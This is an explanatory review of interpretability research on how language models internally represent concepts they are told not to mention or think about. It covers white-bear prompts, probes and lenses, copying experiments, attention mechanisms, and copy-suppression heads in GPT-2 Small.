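The replication is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Llama, but weaker evidence about prohibition. Mistral's peak is at layer 0, where the mean is just an average of word vectors and doesn't depend on word order. That peak could come from vocabulary alone, since "Large white mammal living in arctic regions" shares the word "white" with the target and its other words are associated with polar bears. Gemma's peak can't be explained so simply, because it is at the final layer, after every layer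 has contributed.

The ordering of the three conditions is also hard to interpret, because the requested prompt names the bear and the forbidden one only describes it. The request could score higher because of the name, because it is a request, or both. A prompt that asks for "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" would separate these explanations. Every comparison reached p < .001, but the tests counted each layer of each prompt as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the tests understate the uncertainty.

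In all three models, the difference from the absent baseline is smaller in the middle layers. For Llama, it averages 0.435 in the early third, 0.336 in the middle and 0.472 in the late third. This dip may be a general feature of how these models process text, rather than a sign that the model suppresses the concept and then fails to keep it suppressed. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip with ordinary text and no prohibition. Their probes could identify the token at a position most easily in the earliest layers, least easily around mid-depth, and somewhat more easily again later. Many of their tests of meaning also showed a dip at similar depths.

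### Attention to the forbidden word

A decodable concept might be sitting in the activations unused, so Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how much attention Llama's heads give to the concept's tokens. They had expected prohibition to increase it. On average it went slightly down, from about 1.2% of attention when the prompt requests the concept to about 1.0% when it forbids it. (The running text of their paper gives 0.1% for the forbidden condition, but that is incompatible with the difference of 0.19 percentage points that they report beside it.)

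A few heads instead gave the concept's tokens more attention under prohibition than under request. The increase was 6.8 percentage points for head 4 in layer 14, and the ten largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. These effects are too consistent to be chance, but they could reflect the templates, which place the concept's name at different distances from the end of the prompt.

The researchers compared "Do not mention white bear" with the unrelated prohibition to test whether any prohibition would have the same effect. Average attention did not differ reliably (p = .55). But this comparison uses only seven pairs, against 129 for the comparison with requests, presumably because few prompts that forbid something else contain words for the target. Its confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.36 percentage points, so it could easily miss an effect as large as the one between forbidding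 and requesting. Head 4 in layer 14 again ranks first (p = .006). Several of the roughly one thousand heads would reach that level by chance, but this head ranks first in both comparisons, which makes it a reasonable candidate for closer study.

Even a reliable difference in attention would show only where a head reads. The head might raise the word's logit, lower it, or pass on something else.

### Hidden words that never appear in the prompt

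Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid a word instead of naming it in the prompt. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each giving hints about one secret word without saying it. Neither the prompts nor the training conversations contained the word, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to imitate. When the researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged over the model's response, the secret word was among the top five candidates for 35% of responses.

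This answers the objection about repeated words but raises another, that the hints reveal the word. A second model that saw only the text guessed the word correctly from 54.5% of responses, so anything that reads the activations at those tokens may be detecting the hints.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on 21 such models. To control for this, the test also ran the original, untuned model on the same conversations. The method sorts activations into regions of similar vectors, and the test kept only the regions that the tuned model reached and the untuned one did not. It used activations only from the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, which are the same in every conversation. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one remaining region had the secret word among its four closest vocabulary tokens. The words "rock" and "salt"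 had no recognisable match.

So a model can represent a word it avoids at positions where neither the word nor its description appears. These results don't establish whether an instruction has the same effect, because these models were trained to avoid the secret word and need it to produce good hints. A model told not to mention a bear doesn't need the concept of a bear to describe pack ice well.

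### Does avoiding a word require representing it?

Ramnauth and Scassellati assume that a model must represent a concept to suppress it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they can't tell from it whether the representation helps the model comply or merely accompanies compliance.

An older intervention shows that the representation has at least some influence on the output. To make a model avoid a chosen word, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) tested a vector computed from prompts containing instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". Adding this vector to the residual stream made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector computed from requests to include the word had the intended effect. The first vector doesn't isolate the prohibition, because it comes from prompts that name the word,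 but it does show that what the instruction leaves in the activations can push the model towards the word. In an ordinary run where the model complies, something else has to outweigh that push.

However, the features that best detect a concept may not be the best ones for controlling it. Agarwal found that directions that separated texts well often did little to increase a concept in the output when added to the model. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress concepts instead, using Gemma 3 4B and Italian cards from the game Taboo. For each forbidden word, they picked the internal feature that responded most strongly to it, then steered the model away from those features without telling it which words to avoid. The model complied on 55.7% of cards, compared with 34.0% without any intervention and 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. Listing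 the words in the prompt therefore does more than suppress the most responsive feature for each word at one layer.

Studies of negation give a reason to doubt the premise. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out Madrid without naming it, much as the description prompts rule out the bear. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced how models handle such questions successfully. Certain attention heads read less from "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", while other components promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". The models did not first retrieve the answer and then use it to decide what to exclude. They also failed often, repeating the original answer in 37 to 71% of the cases where they had known it.

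Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts that name the excluded thing, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the middle layers mostly built a representation of the whole negated phrase, which favoured words like "mammal". They also suppressed "amphibian", but less. Answering in one word is a much narrower task than writing a page without a certain word, so an instruction to avoid a word may work differently. But if it works similarly, a model told not to mention bears in a description of the Arctic could avoid them partly by representing what to write instead, and a probe trained to detect bears would miss that representation.

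## What remains active while the model writes about something else

In the probe experiments, part of the signal came from the forbidden words, because the probes were applied to the prompt that contained them. A copying task removes this problem. A typical prompt is: *Write "They watched the sunset from the rooftop." Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else.* Researchers measure the concept only at the tokens of the copied sentence, which has nothing to do with aquariums and is the same whether the instruction is "think" or "don't think". If the model represents aquariums more strongly at "sunset" under one instruction, the difference must have come from the instruction, through attention heads that attend to it.

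Most of these prompts tell the model not to think about something, rather than not to mention it, so they test whether an instruction can lower a concept's activation in a task where the model would rarely write the word anyway.

### Aquariums in Claude

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, designed the task for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. Lindsey built each concept vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for about 100 unrelated words. He then measured the vector's cosine similarity with the residual stream at each token of the copy.

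About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the aquarium score was high under "think", especially on certain tokens, and much lower but still slightly above zero under "don't think". Lindsey found the same ordering in all nine Claude models tested, so none showed ironic excess. Most still represented the concept above baseline when told not to think about it.

As a baseline, Lindsey used the scores of unrelated concepts in the same activations, and did not run a prompt that left aquariums out. This is a reasonable substitute for a no-instruction baseline when averaged over many concepts, but a particular concept vector can score slightly higher than others on ordinary text, whatever the instruction.

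Lindsey also varied the wording to check whether the model was responding to the instruction or just to negative words near the concept. The score differed little or not at all between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Incentives had almost as much effect as instructions. The score was higher after "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" than after the same sentence with "punished". When the prompt said "If I think about aquariums" instead, the difference shrank or disappeared. So the activations depended on what the prompt asked the model itself to do.

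### Open models come closer to the baseline

A replication on 14 open models, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, found the same gap between "think" and "don't think" instructions in all of them. The baseline was again a set of unrelated concepts. Under "don't think", the concept's representation was near that baseline and often slightly above it.

Another replication, on Google's Gemma 3 27B, added the missing baseline, a prompt that asks for the same sentence without mentioning the concept. Across 50 concepts and 50 sentences, the average cosine similarity under "don't think" was barely above this baseline. The increase over baseline under "think" was at least ten times as large.

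The experimenter then measured the same thing with two other tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned set. Features for the concept were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think", though the experimenter had checked only some of the features by hand. The other was a natural language autoencoder, which describes a single activation in words. A second language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept, using 8 concepts and 16 sentences:

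| Condition | Average over tokens | Highest token in each copy, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Under "don't think", the concept was absent from nearly every description, and the exceptions were isolated spikes on single tokens.

Gemma copied the sentence exactly in all but four of its 2,500 attempts under "don't think". In those four, the sentence involved the concept. When told not to think about snow, Gemma changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white". When told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." It treated "don't think about" as "don't mention", and avoided baking and ovens as well. Four copies are too few to reveal much about the activations, and the experimenter left them out of the averages.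 But they show that the instruction can strongly affect a model's output even when its average concept score is close to the baseline.

The largest comparison, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. It measured how far the instruction "do not think about" moved a concept's activation from its no-instruction baseline, in standard deviations of that baseline across sentences. At the layer where the instruction lowered the activation most, 24 of the 25 models were within 0.6 standard deviations of the baseline. In the other model, Gemma 4 31B, the activation fell to 1.45 standard deviations below the baseline.

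These figures somewhat overstate the suppression, because choosing the best layer for each model would produce a small apparent effect even if the instruction did nothing. In six models, the concept's average activation stayed above its no-instruction level at every recorded layer, although at the closest layer the excess was at most 0.35 standard deviations. Most open models can therefore return a concept they have just read about to roughly its no-instruction level in at least one layer.

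### Fading before the last layer

The unembedding uses only the final layer, so a concept can directly affect the output only if it is still active there. Lindsey found that in the Claude 3 models the concept was still above baseline at the final layer, and describes this as a "motor impulse". In more recent models such as Opus 4.1, the concept grew stronger in the second half of the network but fell back to baseline by the end, a pattern Lindsey calls "silent". The difference is clearest under the "think" instruction, where the concept is more active before the final layer.

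Among the 14 open models, the silent pattern was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models tested, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and absent from the Tulu 3 models. It also depended on the concept. In Qwen3-14B, the representation of "mirrors" faded to baseline by the last layer, but that of "denim" did not.

A concept can remain active in the last layer without the model being close to saying the word, so the term "motor impulse" can mislead. Much of a concept vector can lie in directions that barely affect the output logits. Even in open models where the concept peaked near the last layer, the correct next token of the copied sentence usually kept a high probability. The main exception was the sentence's last token, where the models often favoured a comma under the "think" instruction, as if to continue the sentence.

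When Gemma 3 27B wrote freely under "think", it failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 attempts, mostly because it worked the concept into the sentence. It may have made some of these additions at the end, where the copying task leaves room for more text. The concept also tended to be strongest on words like "the" and "of", where its name could plausibly come next, which may reflect a weak tendency to say the word. Kowalski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models, where the trace left under "do not think" was strongest on punctuation and words like "the". Their explanation is that copying such tokens may take up less of the residual stream, which leaves more room for other content.

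Why the concept fades is unclear. Lindsey suggests that more capable models are more certain of the next token, whose representation then drowns out everything else. The 14-model replication tested this by comparing the layers where a model became confident of the next token, as measured with the logit lens, with the layers where each concept declined. Models usually became confident before the concept declined, as the explanation requires. But within a model, the point of decline varied by about 4 to 16 layers across concepts, while the point of confidence varied by less than 5, and the two were at best weakly correlated. Growing confidence may help a concept fade, but something about the concept itself must also affect when it fades.

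### Forbidding a concept, ignoring it and merely mentioning it

The Jacobian lens gives different results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it to compare several instructions in a copying task on Claude 4.5 models. They counted a trial as positive if the target word ranked first in the lens at any layer and position in the copied text.

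The rate was near zero without any instruction and much higher when the model was told to focus on the concept. When the model was told to ignore the concept, for example with "X is irrelevant to this task", the rate fell in between. The rate under the focus instruction generally rose with model size.

An appendix to the paper adds two conditions that change how these results look. In one, the prompt mentions the target without any instruction about it. In the other, it forbids the thought directly: "whatever you do, do not think about X". The researchers wrote five to eight versions of each instruction. For concepts and arithmetic problems, the results were:

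| Instruction | How often the target topped the lens |
|---|---|
| None, target not mentioned | Almost never |
| Ignore | Well below the rate for a bare mention |
| Don't think | About the same as for a bare mention |
| Bare mention | On most trials |
| Focus | Slightly more often than for a bare mention |

Most white bear comparisons lack a control prompt that only names the concept. Directly prohibiting the concept raises its activation far above the level seen when the prompt leaves it out, but barely changes it compared with a prompt that only names it. Gurnee and colleagues call the increase a white bear effect, but naming the concept seems to account for nearly all of it. Telling the model to "ignore" the concept does lower its activation compared with only naming it, though it stays above the no-instruction baseline.

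The model seems to suppress a concept more easily when the prompt calls it irrelevant than when the prompt forbids it, possibly because a prohibition makes the concept part of the task and the model has to keep track of it. However, in the 14-model replication, which used cosine scores, the "focus", "irrelevant" and "whatever you do" wordings gave no more control than plain "think" and "don't think". The advantage of "ignore" may therefore be specific to Claude or to the lens.

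Wording also matters within a single condition. In a third task, Opus 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line. Between 14% and 56% of the lens's top-ranked number words were correct, depending on how the focus instruction was worded. A result based on one or two prompts could easily reflect the researchers' choice of words.

### "Damn"

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what else appears in the lens when a model is told not to think about something. They asked a chat model to copy the sentence about the crooked painting without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, and gave the same task to its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Both models copied the sentence perfectly. The bridge appeared in the lens in both, and "damn" also appeared in the chat model.

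They repeated this with 40 concepts, most of them famous names, and counted how often certain words reached the lens's top five at any token of the copy:

| Words in the lens under "don't think" | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% |
| "Damn" | 82% | 30% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model is assessing its own thinking and detecting that it has failed.

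The instruction alone could explain the result. People who write about trying not to think of something often write about failing, so a model could associate the request with failure before it has done anything. Assistant training might strengthen that association by teaching the model to treat the request as addressed to itself. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, produces the words. This experiment could not easily separate the two because the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful suppressions for comparison. Testing a prompt that suppresses the concept more effectively, such as the "ignore" wording, could show whether "damn" disappears when the concept does.

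### Why the measurements disagree

The results range from almost no activation under "don't think" to as much as a bare mention produces:

| Models | Measure | Compared with | Result under "don't think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Claude models | Average cosine | Unrelated concepts | Above baseline in most |
| 14 open models | Average cosine | Unrelated concepts | Near baseline, often slightly above |
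| Gemma 3 27B | Average cosine | Prompt without the concept | Barely above baseline |
| 25 open models | Average projection at the best layer | Prompt without the concept | Near baseline in nearly all |
| Claude 4.5 models | First in the J-lens at any layer and position | Prompt without the concept | Far above baseline |

Much of the disagreement could come from averaging. Suppose a copied sentence has 12 tokens, and the concept's cosine is 0.02 at 11 of them and 0.14 at the other. The average is only 0.03, which might be indistinguishable from baseline. But if the word ranks first in the lens at that one token, the trial counts as a full positive. The same effect appears in the Gemma descriptions, where the score for "don't think" was about 2% of the score for "think" when averaged over tokens, and about 11% when taken from the highest token in each copy.

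In the experiment with 40 concepts, the concept reached the top five at least once in nearly every trial under both instructions. Counting those trials therefore couldn't show whether "don't think" made the concept weaker or briefer. Without an instruction, the concept almost never reached the top five, so these appearances aren't random noise.

The choice of baseline affects how small an effect one can detect. Scores for unrelated concepts vary widely, and in Gemma their spread was larger than the whole difference between "think" and "don't think". A concept's score may therefore have risen even if it falls within the range for unrelated concepts. Comparing the same concept and sentence with and without the instruction removes most of this variation, which let the Gemma replication detect a difference too small to stand out from that range.

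Kowalski and colleagues also used a different score. They multiplied the cosine by the length of the residual-stream vector, which gives the projection onto the concept's direction:

$$p = h \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|} = \|h\|\cos(h, v)$$

In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the result depended on whether cosine or projection was measured. Under "do not think", the cosine stayed above baseline, but the vector became shorter, which brought the projection back towards baseline. With invented numbers, a vector of length 1,000 with a cosine of 0.050 has a projection of 50, and so does a vector of length about 909 with a cosine of 0.055.

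The projection measures how much of the concept's direction is in the residual stream. The cosine may be a better guide to what the next layer receives, because models like Gemma rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. Shortening the whole vector therefore barely changes how much of the concept that layer receives. If so, the slight excess in the cosine is a real trace of the forbidden concept, even though the projection hardly shows it.

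The lens and the concept vector also measure different parts of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues could build only part of a concept vector from J-lens directions. That part holds 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$). If an instruction changes only that part, the cosine with the full vector changes about a quarter as much as it would for an equally large change along the whole vector. The lens reading could therefore change clearly while the cosine changes little.

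Another of their experiments suggests that instructions act mainly on this part. The researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens. But a probe for real Python code, with the J-lens directions removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, while actual Python code moved it by at least three. Three similar tests, on verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, showed the same pattern. The researchers did not test a prohibition this way, but if "don't think" works the same way, a concept vector would understate the instruction's effect.

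The two measures also need not agree mathematically. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the averaging used to compute the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts and later tokens. Such a direction can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in the activations, so a word can rank first in the lens while contributing very little to the activation vector.

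There may still be a real difference between models. Claude may be worse than most open models at suppressing a forbidden concept, or its training may make it respond differently to the request. The developers of the Tulu 3 models released versions from successive training stages, so the effects of each stage can be compared. Training on pairs of better and worse answers narrowed the gap between "think" and "don't think" in both sizes of Tulu tested, which hints that training matters.

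### Do instructions tag words for attention?

The copying results don't show how a representation of aquariums gets into the activations at "sunset", or why it is stronger under one instruction than the other. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads read fairly indiscriminately from everything earlier in the context. These heads would carry a little of every concept in the prompt to every later token, which would explain the faint signal even under "don't think".

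For the difference between instructions, Lindsey proposes that the model computes how worthy of attention a word or sentence is and stores the result as a kind of tag. A head decides where to read by comparing a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k_j$ from each available position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on position $j$ is:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)}$$

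A tag would be an addition to the key that raises or lowers $q \cdot k_j$ for certain heads. Suppose a head can read from 20 tokens that all score 0, so each gets 5% of its attention. If "think about" raises one token's score to 2, that token gets 28%. If "don't think about" lowers it to −2, the token gets 0.7%. An exponential is never zero, so an ordinary negative tag can make the concept's contribution very small but can't remove it. This would produce the pattern seen in most open models, a large signal under "think" and a trace under "don't think".

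The incentive prompts had much the same effect as instructions, even though they didn't tell the model what to do, which supports the idea that the mechanism is general. Lindsey suspects that it developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that "think about" uses the same mechanism. In the 14-model replication, even models with under a billion parameters showed the effect, and it had no clear trend with size. This favours a simple attention mechanism over anything like a model monitoring its own thoughts. Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that average attention dropped slightly under prohibition also favours this explanation, although a few heads in their study showed the opposite.

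Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence that some heads specialise in carrying concepts. They identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers whose weights were best suited to copying J-lens directions from one token to another. Ablating these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept inserted into its activations from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads from the same layers caused no such fall. In ordinary text, ablating the selected heads changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore seem to matter much more for making a concept available later in the text than for choosing the next word. The researchers did not test whether an instruction changes what the heads read.

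The incentive prompts also limit where a tag could be. "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" and its "punished" version are identical until the last word. A transformer's activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so its activations at "aquariums" are the same in both prompts. The tag would therefore have to be on a later token, such as "rewarded" or the full stop, which would also need to carry information about aquariums. Alternatively, the instruction could change the queries, so that the tokens of the copy attend to different information. The same applies to "X is irrelevant to this task", where the concept comes before the part that dismisses it.

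Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. One could run the "rewarded" and "punished" prompts, patch the keys at the last few prompt tokens from the first run into the second, and measure how strongly the concept is represented while the model copies the text. If the representation strengthened, the keys would be carrying the tag. If it strengthened only after patching the queries at the copied tokens, the instruction would be changing what the model attends to.

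## Copy suppression: attention heads that lower a word already in the text

Some attention heads find a word in the earlier text and make the model less likely to repeat it. The original evidence suggests that the best-known of these heads lowers a word's probability because the model is about to repeat it, whether or not the word is forbidden. These heads also look well suited to obeying an instruction like "Do not mention polar bears", and at least one later paper instead describes the best-known one as a detector of forbidden words.

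### Heads that lower the right answer

Researchers first noticed these heads because they seemed to make correct answers less likely. One standard test for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Late in the model, a few heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Others, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The model still predicts "Mary", but with a lower probability than it would without the negative name movers.

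A second test repeats a random sequence of tokens. If "lamp seven green" has appeared once and the model now reads "lamp seven", the right continuation is "green". Induction heads and anti-induction heads both find the earlier "lamp seven green", but induction heads raise the logit for "green" and anti-induction heads lower it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains both kinds of negative head with a single mechanism. It focuses on L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (numbering starts at zero, so this is the second-to-last layer). L10H7 scored higher than any other head in the model on both tests. It lowers the right answer in these tests because copying happens to give the right answer there. In ordinary text, a word the model is about to copy is often wrong, so lowering it helps on average.

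### From "love" to "war"

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should end in "war", but earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again. At the position of "and", L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

An invented calculation shows how this can change the answer. Suppose "love" has a logit of 12 before the head acts, "war" has 11, and no other word matters. The probability of "war" is

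$$\frac{e^{11}}{e^{11} + e^{12}} \approx 0.27$$

If the head takes 2 off the logit of "love", this becomes

$$\frac{e^{11}}{e^{11} + e^{10}} \approx 0.73$$

The head did nothing to "war", which became the top prediction because it was already in second place. If "peace" had been in second place, the same subtraction would have produced "love and peace".

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' summary of their work, reports that GPT-2 Small predicts "love and love" when they ablate L10H7. The head makes similar corrections in web text. It makes a third "Adobe" less likely and "passwords" more likely after "Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and does the same for "cocaine" and "alcohol" after "cocaine and".

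To check whether such cases are typical, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its total benefit. All three steps occurred in 80% of the sample. First, the logit lens, applied to the head's input, ranked a word from the context among the model's ten most likely continuations. Second, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention. Third, that word's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

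### Where the head looks and what it writes

An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it writes. Researchers call the first its QK circuit, after the queries and keys, and the second its OV circuit, for output and value. Leaving out normalisation, the two are:

$$\text{score}_{ds} = h_d^\top W_{QK}\, h_s \qquad \text{logits added} = a_{ds}\, W_U W_{OV}\, h_s$$

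Here $h_d$ is the residual stream at the current position $d$, $h_s$ is the residual stream at an earlier position $s$, and $a_{ds}$ is the attention weight computed from the score. The matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are fixed after training, so researchers can calculate what the head would do with any pair of words without running the model.

For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention score for every pair of words in the vocabulary, with one word predicted at the current position and the other appearing earlier in the text. For 95.72% of predicted words, the score was highest when the earlier word was the same word, so the head would attend to it more than to any other word that could have appeared earlier.

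GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the output, so a head that looked for repeats of the current word might produce a similar table. The researchers tested this by replacing the predicted word in the query with the current word. The match became much weaker, so L10H7 looks for the word that may come next rather than for repeats of the current word.

To analyse the OV circuit, they assumed that the head attends to a single earlier word and calculated how every logit would change. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten words that the head would lower most, and for 98.86% it was among the 5% that the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". One appearance of such a word is weak evidence that it will appear again, so a model has little reason to copy it in the first place.

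Results on real text were similar. When the head placed more than 10% of its attention on an earlier word, that word was among the ten it lowered most 78.24% of the time. The word it lowered most was often a close variant, such as "prison" after "prisons" or "wrapping" after "Wrap". If the head treats "bears" the same way, a prompt containing "bears" could make it lower "bear" too. McDougall and colleagues counted only different forms or spellings of the same word as variants, so this doesn't show that the head lowers synonyms.

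### How much of the head's work this explains

To measure how much of L10H7's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that the head does. At each position, they kept the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model rated most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with an average. From each kept token's output, they retained only the part that lowers that token's own logit. At "and" in the example, the head then only reads "love" and lowers its logit.

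They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. As a reference, they also averaged away the head's entire direct effect on the output. The share explained is:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole effect removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

On the 1% of predictions where removing the head did the most damage, the share was 88.1%.

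The figure is less decisive than it looks, because the same ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads that don't specialise in copy suppression. L10H7 scored highest, but partly because the method gives high scores too easily. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on prediction error, but only 45% when the researchers count the size of every change, so that improvements don't cancel out harm.

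A stricter version recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the current position's residual stream that lies along the predicted word's output direction, which is the part that raises the word's logit. This preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for variants of the word and fitting a correction for each vocabulary item raised that to 61%. So the head also responds to information that accompanies a prediction without directly raising the word's logit, which a logit lens reading would miss. In the "Mary" and "John" test, this information comes from the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents.

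### Why ablating a head can change so little

When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the model's preference for "Mary" falls less than removing those heads alone would cause, because later components compensate. This is called self-repair, and copy suppression accounts for some of it. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so most of the negative heads' suppression of it disappears. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10 in the last layer, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Backup heads, which copy the name when the name movers don't, also contribute.

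The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is missing, L11H10 lowers a word more, because L10H7 hasn't already lowered it. Ablating a head that was keeping "bears" out of a text could therefore leave the text unchanged.

### The word has to be predicted first

L10H7 can suppress a word only if the word appears earlier in the text and the model is already predicting it. The word therefore has to be activated before this head can suppress it, much as Ramnauth and Scassellati assume for models in general.

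For example, suppose the head would lower the logit of "love" by 2.5 if it gave the word all of its attention. When earlier layers strongly predict "love", the head might give the word 80% of its attention, which would lower the logit by 2. When they barely predict it, the head might give it 4%, which would lower the logit by only 0.1. Heads often put the rest of their attention on the first token of the text, which adds little to their output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical head's output from that token in GPT-2 Medium is about 19 times smaller than its output from other tokens.

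L10H7 also responds only to a word that the model is close to saying next, so a word can be active or decodable without triggering it. A head like L10H7 would have done little in the citrus experiment, where "orange" was active but had almost no chance of coming next.

The mechanism also can't explain how a model avoids something that the prompt only describes. If the instruction forbids "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", the words "polar bears" are not in the text, so the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to. Some other mechanism must keep the model from mentioning polar bears, at least until it has mentioned them once.

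### Copy suppression doesn't depend on the word "not"

McDougall and colleagues describe L10H7 as responding to a match between a predicted word and an earlier one, and none of the three steps involves a prohibition. They studied the head on ordinary web text, in a model trained only to predict text. Mann and colleagues cite this work when they write that L10H7 reduces the probability of tokens "deemed forbidden", for example because of a negation instruction, but the work doesn't support that description.

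An avoidance instruction could still activate the head, because it puts the forbidden word into the context. Suppose a prompt to GPT-2 Small contains "Do not mention polar bears" and ends with "The ice is home to seals, foxes and polar". If earlier layers predict "bears", L10H7 should attend to "bears" in the instruction and lower the word's logit. It should do the same if the instruction is "Mention polar bears", which contains the same word. It might even lower the logit more, since a request would probably make the model predict the word more strongly. Copy suppression alone therefore can't explain why a model responds differently to the two instructions.

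An instruction might still affect the head indirectly, by changing what earlier layers predict or what they write at the forbidden word. McDougall and colleagues give no evidence for this, but their account allows it, since they acknowledge that they can't say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

Their evidence suggests instead that the head improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Training penalises a confident wrong prediction heavily but gives little extra credit for raising a correct one from 95% to 99%. Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on a few words and make the model more overconfident, while L10H7 spreads probability out and makes it less overconfident. L10H7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, though its average effect is positive. This looks like a general hedge against copying rather than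 a way of detecting that a particular word shouldn't appear.

A similar mistake occurred with true and false statements. Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is" and found that L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer. They suggested that these heads promote facts by suppressing the copying of false statements. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and tested that explanation.

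Multiplying these heads' attention to the stated answer by 10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. With the same change to randomly chosen heads in those layers, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood. Campregher and colleagues then replaced each falsehood in the prompt with the truth. With the same tenfold increase, GPT-2 repeated the true answer less than 70% of the time, so the heads suppress copying in general rather than only the copying of falsehoods.

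Campregher and colleagues also replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Repeat", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". In GPT-2, the important heads favoured the same answer with every opening, though the strength varied somewhat. None of these openings forbids anything, so they don't test a prohibition directly. But even "Repeat" didn't change which answer the heads favoured, which is some evidence that they don't respond to instructions.

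### Copying develops before suppression

The analysis of L10H7 is several years old and concerns a very small model, so its wider relevance depends on whether other models have similar heads. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK analysis on GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly lowered the correct name in that model. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. One theory is that such heads form because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, which could push the model towards repeating the current word, and the heads correct for this. The Pythia results are evidence against this theory because those models have such heads even though they use separate matrices.

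Another theory is that models first learn to copy too readily, and suppression develops to correct this. McDougall and colleagues suggested testing this theory on checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied checkpoints of three Pythia models using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John.

Early in training, all three models went through a period of preferring "John", the repeated and wrong name, to "Mary". At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although it was still getting better at predicting text in general. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced what these heads read at the first "John" with information from a different name, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which shows that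 they were copying the name they read there rather than favouring "John" for some other reason.

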